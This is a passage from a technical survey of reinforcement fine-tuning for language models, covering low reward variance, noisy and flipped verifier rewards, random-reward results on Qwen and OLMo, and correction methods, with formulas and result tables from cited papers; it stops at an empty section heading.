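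In *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023) proved a looser bound, proportional to $\mathrm{std}(r)^{2/3}$, and looked for the effect in two small early language models, GPT-2 and T5. In three of seven text-generation datasets, many prompts had a low average reward with almost no spread. PPO raised the reward less on these prompts than on others. On one of the three datasets, which asks questions about stories, PPO reached a reward of 0.10. Higher learning rates, more random sampling and a bonus for randomness all did worse, but PPO reached 0.54 when the model first imitated example answers. After imitating answers to 1% of the prompts, PPO reached 96% of the reward it achieved after full imitation training.

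Adam doesn't help, because it rescales the gradients from all the prompts in a batch together. Poor sampling can't be the only cause, because reinforcement learning still made very slow progress on the flat examples in small classification tasks where Razin, Zhou and colleagues could compute the gradient exactly.

### Accurate reward models that train slowly

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, extended this result from a single gradient to a whole training run. They proved that the time needed to raise the expected reward on a prompt by a given amount is at least

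$$C \times (\text{average reward variance at the start})^{-1/3}$$

where $C$ depends on the size of the gain, the response length, the KL penalty and the network. Dividing the variance by 1,000 therefore raises the minimum time tenfold. The limit applies to the true reward as well as the proxy. A small initial gradient wouldn't be enough to prove this, since the gradient might grow quickly, but the proof shows that the reward variance can grow only slowly while it is small.

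Accuracy, the share of response pairs that a reward model ranks correctly, doesn't appear in this formula. For a simplified policy with a separate logit for every response, they also proved that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow, while training with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly can be fast. Training can be fast with the inaccurate model if it scores a single good response far above the rest and the policy already writes that response with reasonable probability.

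These theorems assume exact gradients and infinitesimally small steps. The proof uses a reward model that makes training slow because all its scores are squeezed into a tiny range, but in practice Adam would largely cancel such a uniform change of scale. Low reward variance is harder to fix when it affects only some prompts, or when the gaps between scores are no larger than the reward model's errors.

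To test the theory, Razin, Wang and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with RLOO on prompts from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of ranked responses. They used ArmoRM, a strong existing reward model, as a stand-in for the true reward. They trained five proxy reward models on different mixtures of response pairs from the dataset and pairs written by the policy. ArmoRM labelled all the pairs. They also made a perfectly accurate reward model with low variance by multiplying ArmoRM's scores by 0.001 on half of the prompts.

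| Reward used in training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on the dataset's responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy, 100% policy pairs | 0.63 | 66% | 63% |
| Proxy, 75% | 0.62 | 66% | 73% |
| Proxy, 50% | 0.56 | 64% | 76% |
| Proxy, 25% | 0.44 | 62% | 75% |
| Proxy, 0% | 0.31 | 59% | 76% |
| True reward | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward, shrunk on half the prompts | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |

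The rewards are scaled to have a standard deviation of 1 across all prompts and responses, so a within-prompt variance of 0.63 means that 63% of the total variance comes from differences between responses to the same prompt. The rest comes from differences between the prompts' average scores, which RLOO's baseline removes.

The perfectly accurate reward model with low variance raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate models did. In the first couple of epochs, training on one proxy raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself. Over longer runs, the true reward levelled off sooner with proxies and sometimes fell. Accurate reward models moved the policy less from its starting point for the same gain in true reward.

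After one epoch, reward variance had a correlation of 0.98 with the gain in the reward used for training and 0.83 with the gain in true reward. The second correlation is less reliable, because it was only 0.26 to 0.41 in three repeats with a smaller policy, different initial training or a different true reward. Each correlation was also calculated from only a few reward models.

The size of the reward gaps doesn't fully explain these results. In another repeat, Razin, Wang and colleagues rescaled the rewards so that every reward model had the same average variance within prompts. The variance before rescaling still correlated at 0.94 with the gain in training reward, though only at 0.28 with the gain in true reward. One likely reason is that a single scaling factor can't fix a reward model that separates responses well on some prompts and hardly at all on others. The shrunken reward is an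 extreme case, because it removes nearly all the training signal from half of the prompts.

### Why one reward model suits some policies and not others

Reward variance depends on which responses the policy writes. Suppose responses A and B are equally good, but one reward model gives 1 to A and −1 to every other response, while another gives 1 to B and −1 to every other response. If a policy writes A 10% of the time and B once in a million, its reward variance is 0.36 under the first model and about 0.000004 under the second. It would learn quickly from the first and hardly at all from the second, and the reverse would be true of a policy with the two probabilities swapped.

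Razin, Wang and colleagues looked for a milder version of this effect with four public reward models. The table shows the gain in true reward for three policies, averaged over three runs.

| Reward model | Pythia-1B | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-Gemma-2-2B | 0.176 | 0.280 | 0.105 |
| GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | 0.148 | 0.278 | 0.124 |
| RM-Tulu-V2-8B | 0.173 | 0.320 | 0.097 |
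| RM-Gemma-2B | 0.108 | 0.274 | 0.101 |

RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance for all three policies and produced the largest gains in its own score. But it was the least accurate on the policies' responses, and it never produced the largest gain in true reward. High variance speeds up training towards responses the reward model scores highly, including those it overrates.

The best reward model differed between these three policies. For the three policies of about 3 billion parameters, however, GRM-Llama-3.2-3B always had the highest average, though in one case its lead was smaller than the variation between runs. The experiments therefore support testing a reward model on the policy it will train, but they don't show that the best choice usually changes from one policy to another.

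### Groups that are all right or all wrong

With a right-or-wrong reward, the reward variance is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the policy's success rate on the prompt. A group of $G$ responses produces no gradient if all are correct or all are wrong, which happens with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$.

| Success rate | 4 responses | 8 responses | 64 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | 0.8% | almost 0% |
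| 10% or 90% | 65.6% | 43.0% | 0.1% |
| 1% or 99% | 96.1% | 92.3% | 52.6% |

As a policy improves, more prompts produce no gradient, so the effective batch shrinks and the gradient estimate becomes noisier. *DAPO* (2025), which introduced the GRPO variant of that name, uses dynamic sampling to keep the batch full. It samples new prompts until every group in the batch has at least one correct and one wrong response. With eight responses per prompt, this requires sampling about 1.8 groups for each usable one at a success rate of 90%, and about 13 at 99%.

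Dynamic sampling biases training towards prompts of medium difficulty, as *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) objects, but plain GRPO has the same bias because the discarded groups would have contributed nothing to the gradient. Suppose a prompt produces a mixed group with probability $q$ and has an average gradient of $g$ over all groups. Its mixed groups have an average gradient of $g/q$, but they enter the batch in proportion to $q$, so the two factors cancel and the prompt keeps its original weight. *Reinforce-Ada* is right that dynamic sampling doesn't create a signal for prompts that are too hard, and it instead varies the number of responses per prompt. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) increases the advantage of rare correct responses to hard prompts.

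In *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025), dynamic sampling raised the training objective but not accuracy, and it used more computation. This is weak evidence against DAPO's method, because the paper describes a version that can remove the correct responses from a group, whereas DAPO discards whole groups.

### Does adding noise help?

In *ReDit*, Wei, Yu and colleagues (2025) propose adding a small random number with mean zero to every right-or-wrong reward, so that the rewards in a group almost never tie. In their main experiments, they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct using GRPO with groups of four, adding either uniform noise of up to 5% of the reward or normally distributed noise with the same variance. They report steadier gradients and much faster learning. The table shows test accuracy in percent, using the better of the two kinds of noise at each point.

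| Test | Before training | GRPO, 9,000 steps | ReDit, 1,000 steps | ReDit, 9,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 84.9 | 89.1 | 89.2 | 90.8 |
| MATH, competition problems | 39.0 | 48.0 | 50.0 | 52.6 |
| Geometry3K, geometry with diagrams | 40.4 | 43.1 | 43.7 | 44.7 |

The noise carries no information about which responses are better. Noise drawn anew each time a response is scored averages out of the expected gradient, as Wei and colleagues prove, so it can't make a flat objective steeper. They nevertheless argue that the noise speeds up learning by increasing the reward variance in the theorem of Razin, Wang and colleagues. The theorem doesn't support this argument, because it applies to a reward that is a fixed function of the response. It also gives only a minimum training time, and lowering that minimum doesn't guarantee faster training.

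The gradients no longer vanish, probably because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four correct answers receive noisy rewards of 1.02, 0.99, 1.01 and 0.98. After the division, their advantages are 1.26, −0.63, 0.63 and −1.26, as large as those in a group with real differences. GRPO then randomly makes some correct answers more likely and others less likely. These updates cancel on average, so the larger gradient doesn't mean the policy has more to learn from.

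Random updates might still help by keeping the policy from settling too early on one way of answering. They also raise Adam's running average of squared gradients, which would make the update smaller when a rare mixed group appears. Wei and colleagues didn't isolate either effect. ReDit also gained 1.6 points on GSM8K with Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so enlarged noise in tied groups can't easily explain the whole gain.

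They did run several useful controls:

- **Other models.** Earlier work had found that even random rewards can improve Qwen models, so they also tested two Llama and two Mistral models. ReDit gained 2.2 to 3.5 points on these.
- **A learned reward.** Adding noise to a reward model's continuous scores made little difference, with final accuracies of 88.1% and 88.6% compared with 88.2%. This fits the idea that ties matter, since continuous scores rarely tie. But training on those scores without noise reached only 85.0% after 1,000 steps, so smooth rewards alone didn't speed up learning.
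- **Dynamic sampling.** This avoids ties without adding noise, and ended at 88.0%. If ties were the main obstacle, it should have helped.
- **The amount of noise.** Noise ten times as large removed most or all of the gain.

The GRPO baseline in the dynamic sampling comparison is identical to the learned-reward run without noise at every checkpoint, but differs from the main GRPO result. At least one of these rows is probably mislabelled, which weakens both controls. The results also have no error bars. The gain on MATH is too large to come from the choice of test questions alone, but without repeated runs it isn't clear how much comes from the noise.

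### Larger gaps, larger errors

Razin, Wang and colleagues warn that noise may dominate the gradient estimate when reward variance is low, and that multiplying all rewards by a constant would amplify this noise too. In their preliminary experiments, scaling the rewards didn't change the trends. Dividing by each group's standard deviation also amplifies noise, as the near ties in the previous section showed.

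Yang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase*, use a more selective method. They spread out the rewards in each group as far as possible within a fixed range, while preserving their order and their probability-weighted mean under the policy. They report faster training than with GRPO. But this method moves almost every reward to the top or bottom of the range. With a range from 0 to 1, four equally probable responses scoring 0.52, 0.51, 0.50 and 0.47 would receive 1, 1, 0 and 0. The gap between the second and third responses grows from 0.01 to 1, which is harmful if the reward model's errors are larger than 0.01.

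A better reward model can widen the gaps between the rewards of different responses without increasing its errors as much. In the Pythia experiment, training the reward model on pairs of the policy's own responses instead of the dataset's raised the reward variance from 0.31 to 0.63 and accuracy on the policy's responses from 59% to 66%. But accuracy on the dataset's responses fell from 76% to 63%, so such a reward model may need new comparisons once training has changed what the policy writes.

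## Random errors in the reward

A policy can learn from a checker that makes many random mistakes, provided the checker is more likely to accept a correct response than a wrong one. Random mistakes shrink the average update but not the noise around it, so the same progress takes more samples. Most experiments with artificially flipped rewards support this, although the drop in performance varies widely between models. Wrong entries in an answer key are a different problem because they cause the checker to make the same mistakes every time.

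### How errors shrink the signal

Suppose a correct response deserves a reward of 1 and a wrong one deserves 0. Let FP be the share of wrong responses that the checker accepts and FN the share of correct responses that it rejects, and assume that both rates are the same for every prompt and response. A correct response then earns $1-\mathrm{FN}$ on average, and a wrong one earns FP. With $r^*$ for the true reward and $\tilde r$ for the observed one,

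$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r \mid r^*] = \mathrm{FP} + J\,r^*, \qquad J = 1 - \mathrm{FP} - \mathrm{FN}$$

If the policy succeeds with probability $p$, the mean observed reward is $\mathrm{FP} + Jp$. Subtracting this mean as the baseline cancels FP:

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r \mid r^*] - (\mathrm{FP} + Jp) = J\,(r^* - p)$$

The right-hand side is the clean advantage times $J$, so the expected policy gradient is the clean gradient times $J$. Learning slows when $J$ is between 0 and 1, stops at 0 and reverses below 0.

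For example, if the checker reverses 40% of its verdicts, correct responses earn 0.6 on average and wrong ones 0.4, so $J = 0.2$. At 50%, the two averages are equal and the reward contains no information about correctness. At 60%, wrong responses earn more than correct ones.

Gupta and Joshi cite error rates measured on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. A rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, which gives a $J$ of 0.90. A language model used as the checker accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones, for a $J$ of 0.50. These errors were not purely random, so $J$ describes their effect only roughly.

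GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which changes the factor. *Noise-corrected GRPO* shows that the expected gradient is then multiplied by $J\sigma/\tilde\sigma$, where $\sigma$ and $\tilde\sigma$ are the standard deviations of the true and observed rewards. When 40% of rewards are flipped, this factor is 0.2 for a prompt that the policy solves half the time. It is 0.12 for a prompt with a 10% or 90% success rate, because the flips raise the standard deviation from 0.30 to 0.49.

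Adam can't make up for this loss because it divides by the typical size of a gradient, which flips hardly change. GRPO's advantages have a variance of 1 with or without flips, so individual gradients stay about as large and only their average shrinks.

### The cost in samples

To estimate how many more samples a noisy checker requires, assume that:

- the errors are independent from one response to the next;
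- the baseline is the mean observed reward;
- the size of the score function $\psi$ is unrelated to the reward;
- one response's gradient is mostly noise, so its squared mean is negligible.

The variance of one gradient estimate is then about $q(1-q)\,\mathbb{E}\|\psi\|^2$, where $q = \mathrm{FP} + Jp$ is the share of responses that the checker accepts. With a perfect checker it is $p(1-p)\,\mathbb{E}\|\psi\|^2$. Since the mean gradient also shrinks by $J$, reaching the same relative accuracy takes

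$$\frac{N_{\text{noisy}}}{N_{\text{clean}}} = \frac{q(1-q)}{J^2\,p(1-p)}$$

times as many samples. At a success rate of 50% with equal error rates, this is simply $1/J^2$.

| Verdicts reversed | $J$ | Samples needed, 50% success rate | Samples needed, 10% or 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 1.6 times | 2.6 times |
| 20% | 0.6 | 2.8 times | 5.9 times |
| 30% | 0.4 | 6.3 times | 16 times |
| 40% | 0.2 | 25 times | 68 times |

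*Rate or Fate?* gives a milder estimate, in which a $J$ of 0.5 requires about twice as many training steps. It analyzes the expected update, as if every batch were infinitely large. Under that assumption, a run with 40% flips would need five times as many steps to cover the same distance. But the random part of the updates also builds up over those extra steps, and keeping it as small as in the clean run takes another factor of five.

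### Why the endpoint can stay the same

The title of *Rate or Fate?* asks whether noise changes only the speed of learning or also its outcome. The paper groups the possible responses to a prompt into a few recurring types, some correct and some wrong. With one type of each, large groups and small steps, GRPO changes the success rate $p$ according to

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \eta\,\frac{J}{\tilde\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

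where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Everything on the right except $J$ is positive while $p$ lies between 0 and 1. Any positive $J$ therefore takes the success rate to 100% eventually, and any negative $J$ takes it to zero. The paper summarises the first case as "rate, not fate".

This result assumes unlimited training. If a clean run and a noisy run both stop after 1,000 steps, the noisy one has covered less of the same path and ends with lower accuracy.

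It also assumes no KL penalty. With a penalty, the optimal policy multiplies the reference model's odds of a correct response by $e^{J/\beta}$ instead of $e^{1/\beta}$. Suppose the reference model succeeds 10% of the time and $\beta = 0.25$. The optimal success rate is 86% with a perfect checker but only 20% with 40% flips, and longer training can't raise it. *Noise-corrected GRPO* proves that GRPO's endpoint is also strictly lower when its loss includes a KL penalty. When $J$ is negative, the penalty helps by stopping the policy before accuracy falls to zero.

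### Experiments with flipped verdicts

*Rate or Fate?* tested its predictions by training Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO on 10,239 Python problems, with eight responses per prompt and no KL penalty. Unit tests checked whether each response was correct, and the experimenters then flipped some of these verdicts at random. The model solved 12.8% of 594 held-out problems before training. The table shows its accuracy after 1,410 steps, averaged over five runs.

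| $J$ | Wrong responses accepted | Correct responses rejected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The direction of learning changed where the theory predicts, but 1,410 steps are too few to show whether the noisy runs would have caught up. The collapse at $J = -0.1$ was surprisingly severe, possibly because a deteriorating policy writes more responses that exceed the length limit. The training code scores these as wrong, which lowers $J$ further.

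The two runs with $J = 0.3$ differ because most responses were wrong at the start. False positives affected 70% of these wrong responses, whereas false negatives affected only the few correct ones. At a success rate of 12.8%, the reward variance is 0.19 with false positives and 0.04 with false negatives, so by the formula above the run with false positives needs about five times as many samples. The paper instead links the difference to how quickly errors disappear late in training. But its theory predicts faster late progress without false negatives, and the run without them did worse.

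In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained models with PPO while flipping the reward for every answer to some of the questions. According to Gupta and Joshi, Qwen2.5-7B improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500 with 40% of questions flipped, compared with 75.85% without flips. At 50% it learned nothing, as expected. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, although a $J$ of 0.4 should only have slowed its learning. A single number describing the checker, such as $J$, therefore can't predict how much noise a particular policy will tolerate.

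### Flipping whole groups or single responses

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) compared four kinds of flipped verdicts at the same error rate. They trained on 374 short Python problems with three unit tests each and used the share of tests passed as the reward. Each entry in the table gives the best score during training, then the final score, on 90 other problems when 10% of verdicts were flipped.

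| What was flipped together | Qwen3-8B | GLM4-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.900, 0.884 | 0.905, 0.884 |
| All verdicts for a group of responses | 0.891, 0.883 | 0.900, 0.895 |
| One test for the whole group | 0.893, 0.881 | 0.891, 0.869 |
| All tests for one response | 0.864, 0.863 | 0.866, 0.835 |
| One test for one response | 0.854, 0.852 | 0.875, 0.864 |

Flipping the rewards of a whole group did less harm than flipping those of single responses, although $J$ is 0.8 in both cases. A whole-group flip changes every reward from $r$ to $1-r$, which reverses the sign of every GRPO advantage without changing its size. If this happens with probability $f$, a response whose advantage would otherwise be $A$ has an average advantage of $(1-f)A - fA = (1-2f)A$.

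When all eight responses in a group are correct, flipping all their rewards together turns every 1 into a 0, so the rewards still tie and produce no update. Flipping each reward independently with 10% probability breaks the tie 57% of the time. If only one reward flips, GRPO gives that correct response an advantage of −2.65.

Single-response flips therefore add the most relative noise on prompts the policy has nearly solved. At a success rate of 99%, these flips raise the number of samples needed about 15-fold, compared with 1.6-fold for whole-group flips. This fits the results, but most comparisons use one or two runs.

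Plesner and colleagues also tried higher rates of whole-group flips on Qwen3-8B, with three to six runs per rate. The average loss stayed within 1 point at flip rates up to 20% and was about 2 points at 30%. At 20%, the 95% interval ran from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. At 40%, the share of problems solved on the first attempt fell from 81.4% to 75.6%.

These figures probably overstate how well a policy learns to program from noisy tests. A response without a code block received −0.25, and the experimenters never flipped this penalty. The untrained model often failed to finish its answer, so some of its gain may have come from learning to produce a code block, which it could do even at a 50% flip rate.

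### Why the losses vary so much

*Noise-corrected GRPO* found much larger accuracy losses from independent flips. Its main experiments used Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation. In the table, checkers with $J = 0.7$ accepted 10% of wrong answers and rejected 20% of correct ones. For $J = 0.3$, the rates were 30% and 40%. The first two models were trained on GSM8K and the others on harder competition problems. Each noisy result shows accuracy first without and then with the correction described at the end of this section.

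| Model | No flips | $J = 0.7$ | $J = 0.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 74.3% | 69.4% → 71.2% | 62.2% → 68.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 65.7% | 59.8% → 71.0% | 50.2% → 54.7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 48.9% | 39.7% → 43.3% | 34.2% → 39.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 52.8% | 51.0% → 51.7% | 52.6% → 53.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 52.2% | 39.5% → 45.2% | 24.9% → 31.6% |

At $J = 0.3$, the loss without correction ranged from 0.2 points for Llama-3.2-3B to 27.4 points for Qwen3-4B. The paper's largest loss was 30.7 points, for Llama-3.2-1B at $J = 0.1$.

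The training setup probably accounts for part of this. The runs had a fixed length and a KL penalty, so models that learned more slowly finished with lower accuracy. The runs also left out PPO's ratio clipping, and Gupta and Joshi report that restoring it in a short test raised accuracy under noise by about 6 points. These details of the setup don't explain why two models of similar size responded so differently.

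In *VIMPO*, Kang, Feng and colleagues (2026) asked whether a different algorithm would tolerate noise better. VIMPO trains the policy so that its log-probability ratios to the reference model, summed over a response's tokens, track the response's reward relative to the group mean. It then derives a separate advantage for each token from those ratios. The reward affects this advantage only indirectly, which might limit the damage from one wrong verdict.

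One experiment trained Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics with VIMPO and with GRPO, giving each reward an independent 25% chance of being flipped. After 200 steps, the average score on four benchmarks had risen from 21.1% to 35.9% with VIMPO and to 32.2% with GRPO. VIMPO also led by 2.1 points in longer runs without noise, so its lead was only 1.6 points larger with noise. This is weak evidence that VIMPO is more robust to noise, because the comparison relies on single runs of different lengths.

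### Labels taken from the model's own mistakes

Some of the strongest claims about noise came from training on answer keys that were supposedly all wrong. Rulin Shao and colleagues built such a key in 2025 from the incorrect answers of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. On MATH-500, the same model trained on this key scored within 5 points of one trained on correct answers.

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, checked the key and found that many of the "wrong" answers were right. Some problems had several valid answers, and in others the checker had failed to match an equivalent expression. They used GPT-5 Pro to list the valid answers to each problem, applied a symbolic checker and a second language model, and removed 16.4% of the entries. Finally, they checked 100 cases by hand and found no errors.

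They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the remaining 12,769 problems. Compared with clean labels, truly wrong labels lowered scores by 9.0 points on MATH-500, 10.0 on AIME and 8.5 on AMC. The results were no better than those from rewarding any response that put its answer in a box. In experiments that varied the share of wrong labels, the average drop grew from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 at 100%.

Wrong labels of this kind differ from random flips because the error depends on the response. Suppose a policy gives the correct answer to a question 40% of the time, one popular wrong answer 30% of the time and other wrong answers the remaining 30%. If the key contains the popular wrong answer, the checker rejects every correct response and accepts half of the wrong ones. For this question, $J$ is $1 - 0.5 - 1 = -0.5$, and training on more samples only makes the policy more likely to give the popular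 wrong answer.

A label's effect depends on how often the policy gives that answer. If it never does, all responses earn 0 and the label has no effect. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* makes the same point. Labels drawn from the model's own mistakes are especially harmful because the policy already tends to produce them. Zhu and Kang report that the average reward was 149% higher with these labels, while the policy's answers became less varied.

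Accuracy didn't fall to zero even though $J$ was negative on every question, probably because learning a wrong answer to one problem has little effect on the others, while useful habits such as boxing the answer carry over to all of them. That would also explain why training on wrong labels worked about as well as rewarding boxed answers. But when Zhu and Kang allowed several attempts per problem, the model trained on wrong labels solved up to 6.1% fewer problems than the untrained model.

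Replacing the labels with random integers was even worse, and accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model's. The policy could match these labels only by luck. When one response in a group of 16 matches, GRPO gives it an advantage of 3.87, so nearly all the training signal came from wrong answers.

Zhu and Kang also tested the effect of human errors in a dataset for translating questions into database queries. They corrected 372 of 600 examples by hand and trained five models on each version. Models trained on the original labels were 5 to 12 points less accurate than those trained on the corrected ones.

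Zhu and Kang conclude that earlier findings of robustness are invalid. This is convincing for the supposedly wrong answer key, but it doesn't overturn the experiments by Lv and colleagues or Plesner and colleagues, who flipped known verdicts at random. Zhu and Kang object that real checkers normally give the same response the same verdict every time, which limits how far the random-flip experiments apply in practice.

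### How random rewards raised Qwen's scores

Shao and colleagues also rewarded responses entirely at random, which makes $J$ zero. Qwen2.5-Math-7B still gained 21.4 points on MATH-500, compared with 29.1 from correct rewards. Gupta and Joshi note that Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse, and that Qwen's gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer test. They describe three competing explanations for these results.

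With random rewards, upward and downward updates to a token's probability cancel on average unless PPO-style clipping, which GRPO also uses, removes some of them. At the usual limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.1 stops receiving upward updates at 0.12. A token with a probability of 0.9 never reaches the limit, because a 20% rise would take it above 1. The upper limit therefore favours tokens that are already likely. Shao and colleagues suggest that this strengthened Qwen's habit of reasoning in code, which helps it solve mathematics problems.

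Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, analysed this effect for a simplified policy that, like a language model, concentrates most of its probability on a few tokens. The upper limit reduces the policy's variety, while the lower limit, which blocks some downward pushes, increases it, so the overall effect depends on both settings. They argue that reduced variety explains the effects of random rewards across many model families.

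The second explanation is contamination, meaning that the test questions were in the model's training data. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) compared correct rewards with random rewards, inverted rewards and rewards for a common wrong answer. On a new benchmark that couldn't have been in the training data, only correct rewards produced stable gains.

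*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looked for the mechanism inside Qwen2.5 and identified layers that seem to switch the model from reasoning to recalling memorised answers. It counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. This weakens the evidence, because a model that had learned to reason better would show the same change.

The third explanation is that the model was already strong at the task. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) calculates that the clipping effect is too small to provide a learning signal, and reports gains on models outside the Qwen family. It argues that a stronger model writes fewer wrong responses, so random rewards reinforce fewer mistakes. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) also finds that models tolerate noisy or random rewards on tasks they were already good at, and concludes that contamination alone can't explain this.

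Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran the most informative test so far in *Probe with Participation Trophies*. They used newly generated arithmetic problems, so the model could not have memorised the test questions, and saved versions of OLMo-2-7B from different stages of its original training. They gave two of these versions the same responses with the same random rewards. The later version was saved soon after the developers switched to more carefully selected data. The table shows results from 16 runs per row.

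| Source of the responses | Version trained | Accuracy before | Average gain | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | Earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 points | 9.5% |
| Earlier version | Later | 13.5% | 4.5 points | 80.0% |
| Later version | Earlier | 2.5% | 2.9 points | 14.0% |
| Later version | Later | 13.5% | 13.7 points | 57.0% |

The later version gained more even when both learned from identical responses, so the number of wrong responses rewarded by chance can't be the whole explanation. Mao and colleagues suggest that the later version already had abilities it rarely used, and that random updates sometimes brought them out. In another experiment, they replaced the questions with random tokens but kept an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, and one of 32 runs still rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run exceeded 23%.

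The best results with random rewards are not typical. One run reached 80%, but the average gain in that row was only 4.5 points. A model that starts at 13.5% can lose at most 13.5 points but gain up to 86.5, so undirected changes could raise the average if the model has unused ability. This fits a $J$ of zero better than the idea that the model learns mathematics from random rewards.

No single explanation covers all these results. Contamination could explain why Qwen's gains disappear on newer tests, but not the gains on generated problems. In experiments on noisy rewards, a rising score therefore doesn't prove that the policy learned from the reward. A comparison run with random rewards can show how much of the gain would have happened anyway.

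### Correcting for known error rates

If the error rates are known, one can adjust the observed reward so that it equals the true reward on average. The backward correction, which both *Noise-corrected GRPO* and Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Yet Noisy Rewards Under Imperfect Verifiers*, adapt to this setting, is

$$\hat r = \frac{\tilde r - \mathrm{FP}}{J}$$

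If 10% of wrong responses are accepted and 20% of correct ones are rejected, an accepted response receives a reward of 1.29 and a rejected one receives −0.14. Correct responses then average $0.8 \times 1.29 - 0.2 \times 0.14 = 1$, and wrong ones average 0.

The correction removes the bias but not the noise. Dividing by $J$ enlarges the average gradient and its random error by the same factor, so training still needs the extra samples. A small $J$ also makes the corrected rewards very large and sensitive to mistakes in the estimated error rates.

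GRPO's normalisation cancels the backward correction, because the correction only shifts and rescales the rewards. *Noise-corrected GRPO* therefore replaces the observed standard deviation with an estimate of the true one. In a test with Qwen3-0.6B, accuracy was 78.4% without flipped rewards and 75.7% with them. Correcting only the rewards gave 75.4%, while correcting the standard deviation as well gave 77.9%.

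In Dr. GRPO, subtracting the group mean removes the correction's shift, so the correction only divides every advantage by $J$. The experiments used one pair of error rates for all prompts, so $J$ was constant throughout training. Adam would largely cancel a constant factor in the policy update, except that the reward now counts for more relative to the KL penalty. Multiplying $\beta$ by $J$ instead should have much the same effect. Removing a bias also doesn't explain why the corrected Llama-3.2-1B scored 5 points higher than the model trained without flips. The paper suggests that the correction acts as a form of regularisation, but the difference could also be due to variation between runs.

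*Noise-corrected GRPO* also applied the method to existing reward models, after converting their scores to right or wrong. It estimated their error rates on 20% of the data, using correct answers and copies of those answers with altered numbers. One reward model accepted 2.0% of the wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of the correct ones. With that model, the correction raised Llama-3.2-1B's accuracy on GSM8K from 52.5% to 59.2%. Gains were 2 to 5 points in the other mathematics tests and at most 1.5 points in code. Altered numbers may be easier to detect than the policy's own mistakes, in which case the estimated error rates would be too low.

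The forward correction of Cai and colleagues needs only the false-negative rate. This rate can be estimated during training by sending about 10% of rejected responses to a small second checker. Gupta and Joshi report that when false negatives depended on the answer's format, the score was 31.2 with the method and 20.4 without it. When the errors came from real checkers, the corrections gained only 1.2 to 2.8 points over a rule-based reward.

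Both methods assume that the error rates depend only on whether a response is correct. Zhu and Kang broke this assumption by labeling half of the questions with the model's own wrong answers. The forward correction failed even with the true error rates. Dynamic sampling, Dr. GRPO and two other changes to the algorithm also failed, with none clearly beating ordinary GRPO. On MATH-500, the best of them scored more than 3 points below training on clean labels.

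Developers can't use an average error rate to correct the updates, because correctly labelled and mislabelled questions need opposite treatment. The update already points in the right direction on correctly labelled questions, but it points towards a specific wrong answer on mislabelled ones. Developers have to check the labels to tell the two groups apart.

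## Errors the reward model repeats

Annotators make mistakes and disagree when they compare responses. This noise would average out with enough labels for each pair, but annotators label a limited set of pairs once, and the policy trains on scores from a reward model fitted to those labels. The reward model stays fixed while the policy trains, so it repeats any remaining error whenever the policy writes similar text. Sampling more responses only gives training more chances to find the ones that the reward model overrates.

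### From chance to a fixed bias

Suppose bulleted lists make answers neither better nor worse. A dataset contains 100 pairs of equally good answers, where only one answer in each pair has a list, so annotators choose at random. In about 13% of such datasets, at least 58 of the 100 choices favour lists or at least 58 favour answers without them. If 58 favour lists, the best-fitting reward model gives lists a bonus of $\log(58/42) = 0.32$ points. Every list the policy then writes receives this bonus. With $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of writing a list by $e^{3.2}$, about 25.

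More labels would reduce the random error in the bonus. With $n$ comparisons, its standard error is about $2/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.2 for 100 comparisons and 0.02 for 10,000. An error of 0.02 changes the odds by a factor of only 1.2. But more labels don't remove a bias that annotators share. If 58% of people prefer lists whatever the content, a larger dataset only gives a more precise estimate of the same 0.32-point bonus.

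### How large the errors are

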